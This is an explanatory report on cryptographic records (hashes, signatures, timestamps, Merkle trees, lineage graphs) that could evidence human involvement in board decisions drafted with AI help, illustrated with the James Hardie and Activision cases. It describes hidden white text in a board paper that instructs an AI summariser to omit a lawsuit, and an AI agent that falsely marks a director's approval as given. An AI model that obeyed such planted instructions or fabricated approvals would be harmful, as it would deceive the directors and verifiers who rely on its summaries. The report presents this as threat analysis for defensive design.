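# Cryptographic evidence of human involvement in company board decisions

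## Board decisions, AI assistants and the evidence in question

Cryptographic evidence of human involvement in board decisions consists of records that a company makes while its board works and that an outsider can later check by computer to help judge whether people took a decision. Such records can cover the text the directors approved, its drafts and edits, the directors' approvals, and the AI assistant that helped with the papers. Engineers have long used the underlying techniques to protect software updates and date documents, but using them for boards is still mostly a proposal. The idea has become interesting because directors now read summaries written by language models, and some company secretaries start the minutes from a model's draft. These practices make a well-written record weaker proof that anybody thought about the matter, though it was never conclusive.

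### How a board decides, and how anyone proves it

A board of directors governs a company on its shareholders' behalf and oversees the managers who run it day to day. Shareholders usually elect the directors. Some directors also hold management jobs, and the chief executive is often one of them. Non-executive directors come from outside the company and learn about the business mainly from the papers that management sends them.

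The board acts as a body by passing resolutions, which are formal decisions in fixed wording, such as a decision to buy another company on the terms of an attached agreement. At a meeting, a resolution normally passes by simple majority if enough directors attend to form a quorum. A board can also decide without meeting, by written consent, where the directors receive the text and sign it. Many company laws and constitutions require every director to sign, because a director with doubts has no meeting at which to raise them.

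Minutes are the official written record of a meeting. The company secretary, the officer who organises the board's meetings and papers, prepares them, and the board approves them, usually at its next meeting. *Governance, Minutes, And The Rise Of AI* (O'Brien, 2026) advises Canadian boards to record the date and place, who attended, what the board decided, which documents it relied on, and any dissent or conflict of interest, but to leave out the word-for-word discussion. Minutes are meant to show the process behind a decision. Courts that review a board's decision look less at how it turned out than at whether the directors had enough information, examined it critically and gave it time. O'Brien suggests that a note that a "robust discussion occurred with multiple questions asked" can be enough to show this. That advice is sensible for a human secretary who sat through the meeting, but a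 language model can produce the same sentence about any meeting, whether or not anyone asked a question.

A seller or bank that wants proof of a board decision normally asks for a certificate in which the secretary states that the board passed the resolution, with the text attached, rather than for the full minutes. If the matter goes to court, the parties produce the signed minutes, papers, emails and handwritten notes, and the directors testify. In both cases, the proof depends largely on the word of people who attended the meeting.

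This report uses an invented example from here on. A manufacturer has a board of five directors, A to E. A is the chair and B is the chief executive. The board votes 4 to 1, with E against, to buy one of the company's suppliers for $40 million. Before the meeting, each director received a board pack (the papers for the agenda) containing the draft purchase agreement, a valuation of the supplier and an AI assistant's summary of both. The same assistant drafts the minutes. The secretary edits the draft, the board approves it a month later and A signs it.

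### What boards do with AI

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how common such meetings are, mostly because of who answered and what they were asked.

Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board books or meeting materials, and about 45% to prepare for discussions or to compare the company with its peers and market. OnBoard (2026), a vendor of board software, surveyed 531 people in a poll that closed on 1 June 2026 and found that 92% of directors had used AI for board work within six months. Among the directors who use it, 54% summarise board papers, 53% write or clean up minutes, and 33% try to anticipate questions and prepare answers. OnBoard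 sells an AI product for these tasks, so its figures deserve some caution, though the other survey also found that most directors use AI.

Company secretaries know much less about their boards' use of AI. For *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, from 92 public and 14 private companies, in March and April 2026. Of those at public companies, 71% were unsure whether their board or its committees had used AI in meeting-related work over the past six months. 47% said that their company does not expressly support such use, and 51% had no AI policy or guidance specific to the board. Only 8% expected a person to review AI output or check its sources.

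Official adoption is lower still. In Nasdaq's *3rd Annual Global Governance Pulse* (2026), only 8% of respondents said that their board actively uses AI tools approved by the organisation, while another 46% were evaluating them. The fieldwork is older than that of the other surveys. Morrison's *Survey Highlights Opportunities to Enhance Board Materials & Practices* (2026) dates it to November and December 2025, with 701 respondents, 76% of them in the Americas. But the restriction to approved tools probably matters more than the date. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom* cites the 8% alongside a remark in the same Nasdaq study that, by some accounts, about two-thirds of board members use AI in their role as directors. The remainder is "shadow AI", tools that people use without the organisation's approval.

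The exact percentages should carry little weight, because one survey had 104 respondents and a vendor was behind another. The mismatch between directors and secretaries is more informative. If a secretary does not know that director C pasted the valuation into a consumer chatbot on Sunday night, the secretary cannot record it, whatever technology the company later uses to protect the record.

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reported in November that some executives are going beyond summaries and experimenting with digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult discussions. One chief executive has an AI play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks the AI to argue against every deal. This evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from the head of Diligent, which sells board software. It does show how much an AI can influence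 a decision without being used in the meeting. In the example, B could test the case for the purchase against a simulated E, find the argument that E answers worst and open with it. The minutes would record only that B presented the proposal.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes company secretaries using AI to plan agendas, summarise long papers for directors and support draft minutes. Taylor Root's *AI in corporate governance*, a recruiter's account of companies in the London Stock Exchange's FTSE indices, reports that governance staff who use AI for minutes mostly have it write a first draft, then refine and finalise the text themselves. But in an undated note, *AI takes first tentative steps into FTSE 100 UK Boardrooms*, Nail reports that 92% of the general counsel and company secretaries who answered a poll had not introduced AI for minute-taking.

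The quality of human review remains uncertain. For *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, Dotto (2026) gathered evidence from governance professionals between February and May 2026 on behalf of the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the professional body for company secretaries. Participants often described AI minutes and summaries as fluent but "flattened", with too little context, so that someone had to put the meaning back. Of 73 respondents, 46 reported a procedure for a person to audit AI-generated content and 27 reported none. Unauthorised use of public AI tools occurred at least occasionally in 49 cases, and 36 organisations had no policy on keeping or deleting the raw data that AI tools generate from meetings.

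That raw data creates a difficulty of its own. Where there was once a set of minutes and perhaps a notebook, one virtual meeting can now leave recordings, transcripts, chat histories, AI summaries and several versions of the papers, and the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Digital Boardroom Governance*, a guidance note of November 2026, asks which of them is authoritative if they differ. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) raises the same question about the official record and advises companies to say in their policies what counts as formal minutes. (Transcripts also carry legal risks, since opponents in a lawsuit may obtain them.)

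A few boards have gone further and given an AI a seat. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI called SKAI to its board in 2025 with voting rights. Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator holds that the appointment breaches national law. Such cases are rare, and most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons, as Bana and Julka (2026) point out in *The rise of AI board members*. The more common worry is that human directors let AI do their thinking, and outsiders have at least as much reason to worry about this as directors do. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 35% put overreliance on AI outputs and the resulting loss of human judgement among the AI risks that most concern them.

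### Who might doubt a decision, and who might falsify its record

The verifier is the outsider who checks the records. In the example, that could be the supplier's owner, who wants to know before signing that the board authorised the purchase. It could also be a shareholder who thinks $40 million was far too much, an auditor, a regulator or a court-appointed expert. Bana and Julka expect investors to demand more openness about how boards use AI in their decisions. Verifiers have different needs. The supplier's owner needs a valid resolution and has little reason to care how carefully anyone read the valuation, but the shareholder's whole complaint is about how carefully the directors read it.

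Doubt is reasonable only if someone could have falsified the record and had a motive, so it helps to go through the candidates.

Management comes first because it supplies the papers. A board is supposed to oversee the company's executives, but it depends almost entirely on them for its information about the company, as Bana and Julka note. Suppose that B wants the deal. B's staff could instruct the AI assistant to play down a lawsuit against the supplier, and the summary would still look like neutral software output. Or, if the purchase later goes badly, they could replace the valuation in the archive with a more cautious version, so that the directors appear to have known the risk and accepted it.

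A director might want the record to overstate their diligence. For example, a director who never opened the board pack would benefit from a log showing two hours of reading. A director might also let a human or AI assistant click "approve" on a busy day, but after a loss would have reason to deny having approved anything.

The secretary controls the wording of the minutes and usually the archive too. A dishonest secretary, or one under pressure from the chair, could drop E's dissent, add a discussion that never took place or backdate a written consent. Carelessness can also make the minutes false. For example, the AI draft might mention questions about the lawsuit that nobody asked, and the secretary might leave the sentence in because it reads well.

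A software vendor runs the board portal, the site where directors read papers and record their votes, and its staff may be able to change logs that the company cannot. The vendor has little interest in whether the company buys a supplier, but it has an interest in hiding its own faults, such as an update that switched the AI assistant to a different model on the morning of the meeting, or a portal error that showed two directors an old draft of the agreement.

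Finally, an AI agent could do it. An agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as filing documents or sending messages, without a person directing each step. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for evidence about such systems, lists what can go wrong when a company gives agents access to its tools and documents. Records can miss some of the communication between agents, someone can forge the log of what an agent did, it can be unclear whether a human approved a step, and an agent can carry out a different action from the one the human approved. Even without malice, an agent with permission to "complete the board paperwork" might file the wrong version of the agreement, or mark D's approval as given because the approvals from A, B and C had arrived.

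### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Three cryptographic tools underlie all the proposals for closing off such possibilities.

A hash function computes a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest, from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing even one comma changes it. For the functions in current use, there is no known practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. A verifier can therefore recompute a document's digest and compare it with the one the company committed to earlier, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes. If H is the function, then h1 = H(draft agreement), and the same function gives the digests of the valuation (h2), the AI-written summary (h3), the text of the resolution (h4), the AI's draft of the minutes (h5) and the minutes that A signed (h6). *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for evidence about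 AI decisions, notes that a digest does not hide short or predictable content. Someone who has h4 and can guess every word of the resolution except the price can hash the text with each plausible price until the digest matches h4.

A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software combines the private key with h4 to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches h4. If it does, whoever controlled C's private key signed exactly the text whose digest is h4. The check does not show that C controlled the key at the time of signing, or that the text is true. *AIREP* warns that a key holder can put a correct signature on a false report.

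A timestamp token shows that a file existed no later than a given time. The file could be much older, and the token is not evidence that anyone had read it. The idea of timestamping goes back to the researchers Haber and Stornetta, who devised practical ways to make digital documents hard to back-date or forward-date. In the usual form, which the internet standard RFC 3161 describes, the company sends only the file's digest to an outside service, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. *Mandato* (2026), a system that logs the actions of AI agents, uses such tokens to date periodic checkpoints of its log. Its designers plan to move to "qualified" timestamps, which carry a legal presumption of integrity under the European Union's eIDAS regulation. In the example, a token over h2 from the day before the vote would help expose a later swap of the valuation, because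 the new file would have a different digest and an honest timestamping service would not issue a backdated token for it.

### From "the records verify" to "humans decided"

With these tools the company can hand the verifier a bundle of files, digests, signatures and tokens, and the verifier's software can confirm that everything matches. It is tempting to conclude at once that the board made the decision. That step is an inference, and it needs premises that the software has not checked:

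1. This is the exact text that the board approved.
2. The record of how the text arose is true and complete.
3. The directors whom the record names approved the text.
4. The AI assistant ran as the company states.
5. The approvals expressed the directors' own judgement.

Conclusion: humans made the decision.

"Approved" here means that a person accepted the text as it then stood, whether or not they wrote it. Directors have long approved texts drafted by lawyers and managers, and having an AI draft the resolution instead does not by itself make the decision any less theirs.

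Each premise can fail while the others hold. The exact text is in doubt if two versions of the purchase agreement circulated on the day and the company hashed the one the directors did not see. The history is incomplete if the bundle shows the secretary's edits to the AI-written summary but omits B's instruction to leave out the lawsuit. An approval is false if D's assistant signed with D's key. The company's statement about the assistant is false if the model or instructions it names are not the ones that produced the summary. Even if none of this happens, A, B, C and D could all approve within a minute of opening the pack because the summary ended with the words "recommend approval".

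The vote count matters for the premise about the directors. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to pass a resolution, and four approvals are recorded for the purchase. The purchase still has a majority if one of those approvals is false, but not if two are. When every director must sign a written consent, a single false approval leaves it short of the required signatures.

If the text is right, the named directors approved it and the approvals expressed their own judgement, it follows that humans made the decision. That conclusion doesn't need the history of the text or the statement about the AI assistant, but both are evidence about the directors' judgement, which nobody can observe directly. A verifier who knows that the summary came from a known model with ordinary instructions, and that C changed two clauses of the resolution after reading the valuation, has some reason to think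 that C was exercising judgement. If the verifier finds that someone tampered with the summary, that is a reason to doubt it, even if C read every page carefully, because C may have judged a deal that did not exist.

Small doubts about the premises add up. If a verifier is 95% confident of each of the five premises, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. That is a good deal lower than five reassuring results on a screen might suggest. The chance that humans made the decision is at least 77%, since they may well have made it even if a draft is missing and the history is incomplete.

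Most of the uncertainty enters at capture, when an event is first recorded, and before then there is nothing to hash. If the AI assistant writes that the directors discussed the lawsuit for twenty minutes, and the secretary hashes, signs and timestamps that sentence the same evening, every later check will succeed whether or not the sentence is true.

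## Fixing the exact text the board approved

Two well-known companies have ended up in court over the exact text their boards approved, although the premise that a verifier holds that text sounds like the easiest of the five to establish. AI played no part in either dispute. At one company, a manager took a fresh draft into the meeting and colleagues rewrote it afterwards. At the other, the board approved an incomplete contract.

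### The James Hardie announcement

James Hardie Industries was a listed Australian company, and two of its subsidiaries had made asbestos products. On 15 February 2001 its board agreed to transfer those subsidiaries to a new foundation, which would pay claims from people injured by the products. The next day the company wrongly told the Australian Stock Exchange (ASX) that the foundation had enough money to pay all legitimate claims. In 2007 the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued the directors for approving a misleading announcement. The directors denied approving it.

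The directors' own minutes counted against them. The High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Hellicar* (2012) quotes the entry, in which the chairman "tabled an announcement to the ASX" and the board resolved to approve and send it. But the entry doesn't include the announcement's wording or identify which of several versions was tabled. ASIC's *Appellant's Submissions* (2011) date a draft that claimed full funding to 7.28 pm the day before the meeting. Greg Baxter, who ran corporate affairs, revised the text and emailed it at 7.24 the next morning as "the version I will take to the Bd meeting". Another draft followed at about 9.35, half an hour into the meeting, and another at about 7.42 that evening. The final announcement differed slightly from that last draft too.

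None of the eight people at the meeting who testified at the trial claimed to remember anyone tabling a draft. The company's practice was to keep the final version of an announcement and destroy the rest. ASIC obtained the 7.24 draft from the company's law firm, whose copies had lawyers' handwritten comments, and from a company in a group that held James Hardie shares and had links to two of the directors. The trial judge concluded that the board had approved this draft, but the Court of Appeal found this unproven. In May 2012, eleven years after the meeting, the High Court restored the judge's finding, relying largely on minutes that the board had adopted as correct seven weeks after it met.

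The directors challenged those minutes because of their errors. The minutes gave the present value of the company's payments as $65 million, but slides at the meeting gave it as $72 million. A chronology filed with the High Court of Australia dates the first draft of the minutes to 7 February, eight days before the meeting. The court answered that a mistake in one entry does not make another false, and that the company's general counsel had circulated a revised draft in March.

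The directors also argued that management would not have edited the announcement as it did if the board had approved a definite text. After the meeting, management had changed "will have sufficient funds" to "has sufficient funds" and raised the figure for the foundation's assets from $284 million to $293 million. The High Court of Australia did not accept that approval fixes every word of a text. Whether a published document is the one the board approved "must be determined by more than a literal comparison between texts", and depends on what changed and in what circumstances. The financial controller had altered the asset figure to match the company's accounts, and the other edits did not change the misleading message.

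If the resolution had identified the announcement by its digest, ASIC could have hashed Baxter's file and checked whether it matched. The comparison might still have failed, because the file he emailed had text boxes showing his changes and the copies that ASIC obtained had none, so their digests would have differed. The minutes could also have identified the wrong text if a secretary had added the digest while tidying them in March, because the secretary might have found only the final announcement in the company's files.

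A digest could not have shown that the directors had the draft in front of them. Two directors joined by telephone without a copy, and the trial judge held that they breached their duty by voting for the announcement when they should have asked for a copy or abstained. A digest also would not have helped ASIC with the later edits, because it would have proved that the 7.24 draft and the final announcement were different files, as the directors argued.

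### The Activision merger agreement

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires a board to approve a merger agreement before the shareholders vote on it. In 2022 the board of the video game maker Activision Blizzard approved a draft agreement to sell the company to Microsoft. The deal closed in October 2023, and Sidley's *Delaware Court of Chancery’s Chilly Response to Activision Blizzard Casts Doubt* (2024) puts its value at $68.7 billion.

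The draft was incomplete. Morris James (2024) notes that it did not state the amount Microsoft would pay. It referred 45 times to a disclosure letter, which lists exceptions to the seller's promises in the contract, but the letter was missing. The parties were still negotiating the schedules and had not settled what dividends Activision could pay before closing. The charter of the surviving company was also missing. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Activision Merger Approval Process Violated DGCL*, the board handed the dividend question to a committee, and the full board never reviewed a later version of the draft. Shareholders approved the merger with more than 98% in favour.

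Sjunde AP-Fonden, a Swedish pension fund that held Activision shares, challenged the merger's validity. In February 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. She held that the draft a board approves need not be "execution ready" but must be "essentially complete", as National Law Review's *Delaware Court of Chancery Puts Practitioners on Notice Regarding Voting Formalities* reports. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Requires Compliance With DGCL Provisions* adds that the fund had also adequately alleged breaches of the rules on the notice to shareholders and on the powers of board committees. At that stage the court was deciding only whether the violations were "reasonably conceivable", the test that A&O Shearman's *Market Check* (2024) quotes, so it made no final finding against the directors. In October 2025, years after the merger,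 McCormick dismissed further claims, including one against Microsoft, and let a narrower complaint proceed, as Stempel (2025) reported.

The ruling worried deal lawyers because the practice behind it was common. The court recognised that sophisticated parties may keep negotiating agreements and schedules until a deal closes, according to Cadwalader's *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. Activision Blizzard Inc* (2024). Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 147 of the state's General Corporation Law, in force since August 2024, lets a board approve an agreement in final or "substantially final" form. According to the bill's synopsis, a document is substantially final if its material terms are in the document or the board can determine them from other information it has received or knows. Another new provision, section 268, keeps disclosure letters and schedules out of the agreement that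 the board must approve, unless the agreement provides otherwise.

The gaps in the Activision draft were noticeable without a digest. A digest would have stopped anyone from later adding the price or the missing letter to the archived copy and claiming that the board had approved that version. But comparing files cannot settle whether the draft was complete enough, which is a legal judgement. Section 147 arguably makes that judgement even harder to automate, because what the directors knew now counts. If a banker told them the price aloud, a digest of the draft would not cover it.

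### Choosing which bytes count

A hash function works on bytes, so a company has to decide which bytes are the document before it hashes anything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* warns that otherwise two systems may hash different byte strings while treating them as the same event. The problem is easiest to solve for JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. Two programs might record the terms of the $40 million purchase like this:

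```
{"price": 4.0e7, "currency": "USD"}
{"currency":"USD","price":40000000}
```

The two lines have the same content but different digests. RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, defines one canonical form for such data. Software that follows it removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names, writes every number in one fixed way and encodes the result in UTF-8. This turns both lines into the second one. The rules don't change the text inside fields, so if one program stores "é" as a single character and another stores it as an "e" plus an accent, the digests still differ, even though readers see the same letter.

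Most board papers are PDF or word-processor files. Neither format has a widely used canonical form, so the same text can be stored as different bytes. A modern Word file is a compressed bundle of smaller files, and saving it again can change internal identifiers and dates even if nobody changes the text. PDF files often contain creation times and file identifiers, and two programs can describe the same page with quite different drawing instructions.

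Extracting the words and hashing only those is a bad idea, because formatting can affect a document's meaning. In the High Court's judgment in the James Hardie case, the judges marked changes to the announcement with strike-through and underlining. Software that extracts the plain text loses both, so the old and new figures for the foundation's assets run together as "$293284 million". A contract with a struck-out price has the same problem.

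The practical answer is to freeze one file. The secretary exports the final PDF, the company declares those exact bytes authoritative, and every director receives that file. If someone later opens and re-saves it, the new copy won't match even though the text is the same. These false alarms are a nuisance, but I would still keep the strict rule, because someone could hide a change in any difference that a looser rule ignores.

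### One root for eight documents

In the example, suppose that the board pack contains eight documents. Document 1 is the purchase agreement, 2 is the valuation and 3 is the AI-written summary. The next four are the disclosure schedules, a lawyers' report on the lawsuit against the supplier, a bank's loan offer and a draft press release. Document 8 is an index with the title and digest of each of the others. The company's software hashes all eight to get the digests L1 to L8, then combines them in pairs, where "‖" means joining two values end to end:

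```
L12 = H(L1 ‖ L2)     L34 = H(L3 ‖ L4)
L56 = H(L5 ‖ L6)     L78 = H(L7 ‖ L8)
L1234 = H(L12 ‖ L34)     L5678 = H(L56 ‖ L78)
R = H(L1234 ‖ L5678)
```

This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and R is its root. Changing any of the eight documents changes R.

The tree lets the company prove that one document was in the pack without showing the others. To prove the valuation to a lender, the company hands over the valuation and the sibling digests L1, L34 and L5678. The lender hashes the valuation to get L2, combines it with L1 to get L12, combines that with L34 to get L1234, and combines that with L5678 to get R. If R equals the root in the board's resolution, the valuation was in the pack. Doubling the number of documents adds one digest to the proof, so a pack of 1,024 documents would need ten. Careful designs also put one prefix before documents and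 another before pairs of digests, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate value as a document.

For eight documents, a plain list of eight digests would work almost as well, and a secretary would find it easier to explain. The tree becomes useful with hundreds of files or a stream of routine records. For high-volume systems, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes anchoring only the root and keeping the proofs for individual events in private storage. Proving that a document was absent requires the full index, so the tree should include the index. A shareholder would need it, for example, to show that the pack had no disclosure schedules.

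The board then approves "the purchase agreement that is document 1 in the board pack with root R". The company hashes the finished resolution, including R, to get h4. The resolution cannot be one of the eight documents in the pack, because inserting R would change the resolution's digest and therefore R. A signature or timestamp on h4 covers the resolution and, through R, everything in the pack.

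The resolution should give the root in full, which is 64 characters with SHA-256, a standard hash function. A secretary might print only the first eight, but eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion values, which is too few. By including or omitting a space in each of 16 places, B's staff could make 65,536 versions of the $40 million agreement that look alike, and as many of a $44 million agreement. The software would combine each version with the rest of the pack to compute a root. Pairing every version of one agreement with every version of the other gives about 4.3 billion pairs, and a roughly 63% chance that the roots for at least one pair share their first eight characters. B could show the board one agreement from that pair and sign the other. An outdated hash function carries a similar risk even if the resolution gives the full root. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch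 institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same digest under SHA-1, an older standard.

### When the price changes after the vote

Suppose the supplier's owner demands more money after the vote and B signs an agreement at $44 million, with every other word unchanged. An auditor hashes the signed agreement and combines the result with L2, L34 and L5678. The resulting root differs from R, so B signed a text that the board had not approved.

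The auditor would also get a mismatch if B had only corrected a misspelt street name, so the auditor needs the approved file as well to learn that the difference is $4 million. A company that routinely destroyed drafts, as James Hardie did, would have only a digest that matches nothing in its archive. Signing inside the PDF also makes the file differ from the approved one, so the parties should keep the signature pages in a separate file.

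### Keeping a short record secret

The digests that outsiders receive can reveal more than the company intends. Suppose the secretary records the vote in canonical JSON, with "for" or "against" beside each director's letter, and places the digest in a public log. The company plans to disclose the votes only if a dispute arises. But five directors can vote in only 32 ways, or 243 if abstentions are allowed. Anyone who knows the format can write out every possible record, hash each one and see which digest matches. Canonicalisation makes this easier because it leaves only one way to write each record. An outsider who knows that the vote was 4 to 1 needs at most five tries to identify E as the dissenter.

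The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the software joins to the record before hashing. If the salt has 256 random bits, an outsider must guess the salt as well as the vote, which is practically impossible. The company can later reveal the salt and the record, and anyone can recompute the digest. The company cannot claim a different vote, because it would need another salt and record that give the same digest. Cryptographers call such a digest a commitment.

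Documents in the Merkle tree need salts too. The proof for the valuation includes L1, which the lender could use to guess the agreement's price if the agreement were hashed without a salt. Each document needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt would expose the other documents to the same guessing. The company must keep the salts as carefully as the documents, because even the genuine file will not match its hash without the right salt.

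### Dating the text

So far, the only date on the resolution is the one someone at the company typed. An RFC 3161 token on h4 adds a date from an outside service. The token contains the digest, the time, a serial number and, usually, a random number that the company sent with its request. The random number shows that the reply is not a copy of an old one.

The date is reliable as long as the service is honest and nobody steals its key. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta, proposes a way to rely less on the service's honesty. The service numbers each request, and each certificate includes details of the previous request and a hash that links back to earlier ones. To backdate a resolution, a dishonest service would have to insert it between two certificates that other customers already hold, and the later certificate would not link to it. A company Haber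 and Stornetta founded later published digests in the *New York Times*, where nobody could quietly replace them.

Public logs and blockchains apply the same idea. However, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, the order of entries on a blockchain can reflect fees, batching or network delays instead of the order of events. Two entries a few minutes apart are therefore poor evidence that the board received the valuation before it voted. The hashes are better evidence of order because the resolution contains R, which nobody could have computed without the valuation's digest. So the valuation must have existed before the resolution took its final form.

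A token's "no later than" date can expose a backdated written consent. If the company's policy was to obtain a token the same day, a consent dated 1 February with no token from before March suggests backdating. To show that a file is no older than a given date, the company can include something nobody could have predicted, such as a random number published that morning by a public service. This dates only the file containing the number, because anybody can paste a new number into an old draft.

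A verifier also cannot tell from timestamps which text the board chose. On the morning of the meeting, B could obtain tokens for both a $40 million agreement and a $44 million agreement, and later produce whichever suits B. The root in the resolution prevents this, provided the directors keep their own copies of what they voted on.

### What the directors saw on their screens

Two people can open byte-identical files and see different things. A word-processor file can display today's date, or take a figure from a spreadsheet stored elsewhere. The digest then covers the link to the spreadsheet but not its contents. If B's staff change the supplier's value in that spreadsheet from $31 million to $43 million, the directors see the new figure in a file whose digest has not changed. Some PDF files also contain scripts, or layers that appear on screen but not in print.

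Hidden text raises the opposite problem, because the digest covers words that no director saw. C can't see a sentence in white letters on a white page, but an AI assistant that reads the file's text may well pick it up. If the sentence is an instruction to leave out the lawsuit, the summary could omit it while the agreement looks normal.

Companies can remove much of this risk before hashing. They can convert papers to PDF/A, an archival version of PDF that bans scripts and requires embedded fonts, and remove comments and tracked changes. They should also include every document that a contract refers to as a separate item in the pack. Otherwise, a contract that refers to a disclosure letter can have a valid digest even if the letter doesn't exist. These steps don't show that the board portal displayed the right file to each director. The record of each approval has to show that.

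### Exact digests and "substantially final" approval

Lawyers keep correcting contracts after a board votes, and both the High Court of Australia and Delaware's legislature accept this. Comparing digests shows only whether two texts are identical, so a board that relies on digests has to decide in advance what to do if they differ.

The board could vote again on every change. This is the cleanest solution and probably the right one for a price increase, but few boards would reconvene just before signing to correct a misplaced comma. Alternatively, the board could approve document 1 as a baseline and authorise named people to change it within stated limits. James Hardie's board may have done something close to this. Its minutes recorded a power of attorney that let the chief executive and others amend documents, including stock exchange announcements. The High Court thought this was a considerable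 and perhaps insurmountable obstacle to the directors' argument about the later edits, although no party had raised it.

With a baseline, the verifier hashes the approved draft and the signed agreement to confirm that they are the right files, then reads the differences between them. A record of the intermediate drafts can help explain the changes. A person still has to decide whether each change stays within the limits.

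A board can narrow that question by approving the main terms separately. A short JSON record could hold the parties, price, currency and closing deadline, and the resolution could include the record's digest. Changing the price in the record from 40000000 to 44000000 would change that digest, but correcting a street name in the contract would not. Someone still has to check that the record matches the contract, and the resolution should specify which prevails if they conflict.

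Choosing the terms for such a list is hard because judges can disagree about whether a change matters. When the asset figure in the James Hardie announcement went from $284 million to $293 million, the Court of Appeal considered the change "not a minor matter", while the High Court found it unremarkable. Numerical limits avoid some of these disagreements. Paul, Weiss note that boards fairly often set a minimum late in negotiations on a point such as dividends and ask a committee to do better. In the example, the full board could approve the purchase at up to $42 million. B could then sign at $41 million without another vote, but not at $44 million, and anyone with the resolution and the signed agreement could check the price against the limit.

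## Recording how AI drafts and human edits became the decision

An exact copy of the approved minutes does not show how they were written. The secretary may have rewritten the AI assistant's entire draft or changed only the date. A company can record each step from the source papers to the final text, but the record helps a verifier only if it is true and complete. These are separate problems, because a true record can still leave out a draft. This section covers only whether the record is true. Cryptography can establish who signed a statement about an edit and what the file contained before and after it, but is much less help in establishing where the words came from.

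### What a lineage record contains

A lineage record describes one step in a document's history. When the secretary edits the AI draft of the minutes, the record might look like this:

```
content:    h6 (the edited minutes)
parents:    h5 (the AI draft), h7 (a correction by director C)
actor:      company secretary
action:     edit
time:       4 March, 16:40
signature:  secretary's key, over all the fields above
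```

The content digest identifies the file the step produced, and the parent digests identify the files it came from. A document started from a blank page has no parent digests. The actor is the person or system that did the work, and the action is a word from a fixed list, such as "generate", "write", "edit" or "approve". An approval changes no text, so its content digest and parent digest are the same. The time comes from the signer's clock unless the company also obtains a timestamp token. The signature covers every other field, so nobody without the secretary's key can later change "edit" to "write".

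*PROV-DM*, from the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for such histories. It defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. Each version of the minutes is an entity, and the secretary's editing session is an activity. The secretary is an agent, which the metadata standards body Dublin Core defines as something responsible for an activity or for an entity's existence. An AI assistant fits that definition badly, but PROV's delegation relation can be used to record that the assistant acted on the secretary's behalf.

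PROV can describe how one document depends on another more precisely than the simple record above. The documentation of prov, a software library for the standard, lists revision, quotation and primary source as kinds of derivation. For example, the approved minutes revise the AI draft but only quote the resolution. A company could add such a label to each parent digest so that a verifier would know which earlier text to compare line by line.

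Yamakawa (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, proposes a fuller record for AI tools that lawyers use. It has separate fields for the actor, input, context, action and outcome, and for the person who last approved the work. It also contains two links. One holds the hash of the previous event in the log, which fixes the order of events. The other points to the event that this one responds to, such as the AI output that a lawyer has reviewed. The order alone doesn't show which event led to which, since the secretary may edit the minutes immediately after filing an unrelated lease.

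Small errors in a specification can make untampered records fail verification. Yamakawa's definitions require programmers to remove three fields from an event before hashing it, including the name of the signature algorithm, but the section on hash chains requires them to remove only two and keep that name. Two careful programmers could so compute different digests for the same event. An outside developer ran into a similar ambiguity in an early version of *AIREP*, where the rules allowed more than one reading of which bytes to sign.

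### Following a correction through the graph

In the example, suppose the AI summary says the valuation allows $300,000 for the lawsuit against the supplier, but the valuation actually allows $3 million. C notices the error two days before the meeting and writes a one-page correction, which the secretary emails to the directors. After the meeting, the assistant drafts the minutes from its own summary, the resolution and the secretary's notes, and repeats the wrong figure. The secretary corrects the figure, and the board approves the edited minutes a month later.

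| Document or event | Content | Parents | Actor | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary | h3 | h1, h2 | AI assistant, for B's staff | generate |
| C's correction | h7 | h2, h3 | C | write |
| Resolution | h4 | R | Secretary | write |
| Secretary's notes | h8 | none | Secretary | write |
| AI draft of the minutes | h5 | h3, h4, h8 | AI assistant, for the secretary | generate |
| Edited minutes | h6 | h5, h7 | Secretary | edit |
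| Approval of the minutes | h6 | h6 | Board, with A signing | approve |

In the table, h1 is the draft agreement, h2 is the valuation and R is the root of the board pack. Drawing an arrow from each document to its parents turns the table into a graph. To check the graph, the verifier hashes the approved minutes, finds the record with digest h6 and checks its signature. The verifier then does the same for each parent, and so on back to the documents that have no parents.

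This walk shows that the approved minutes derive from AI text, through h5 and h3. No path leads from h5 to C's correction, so on this record the assistant drafted the minutes without it, which explains the repeated mistake. The correction enters with the secretary's edit, and comparing h5 with h6 confirms that the figure changed then.

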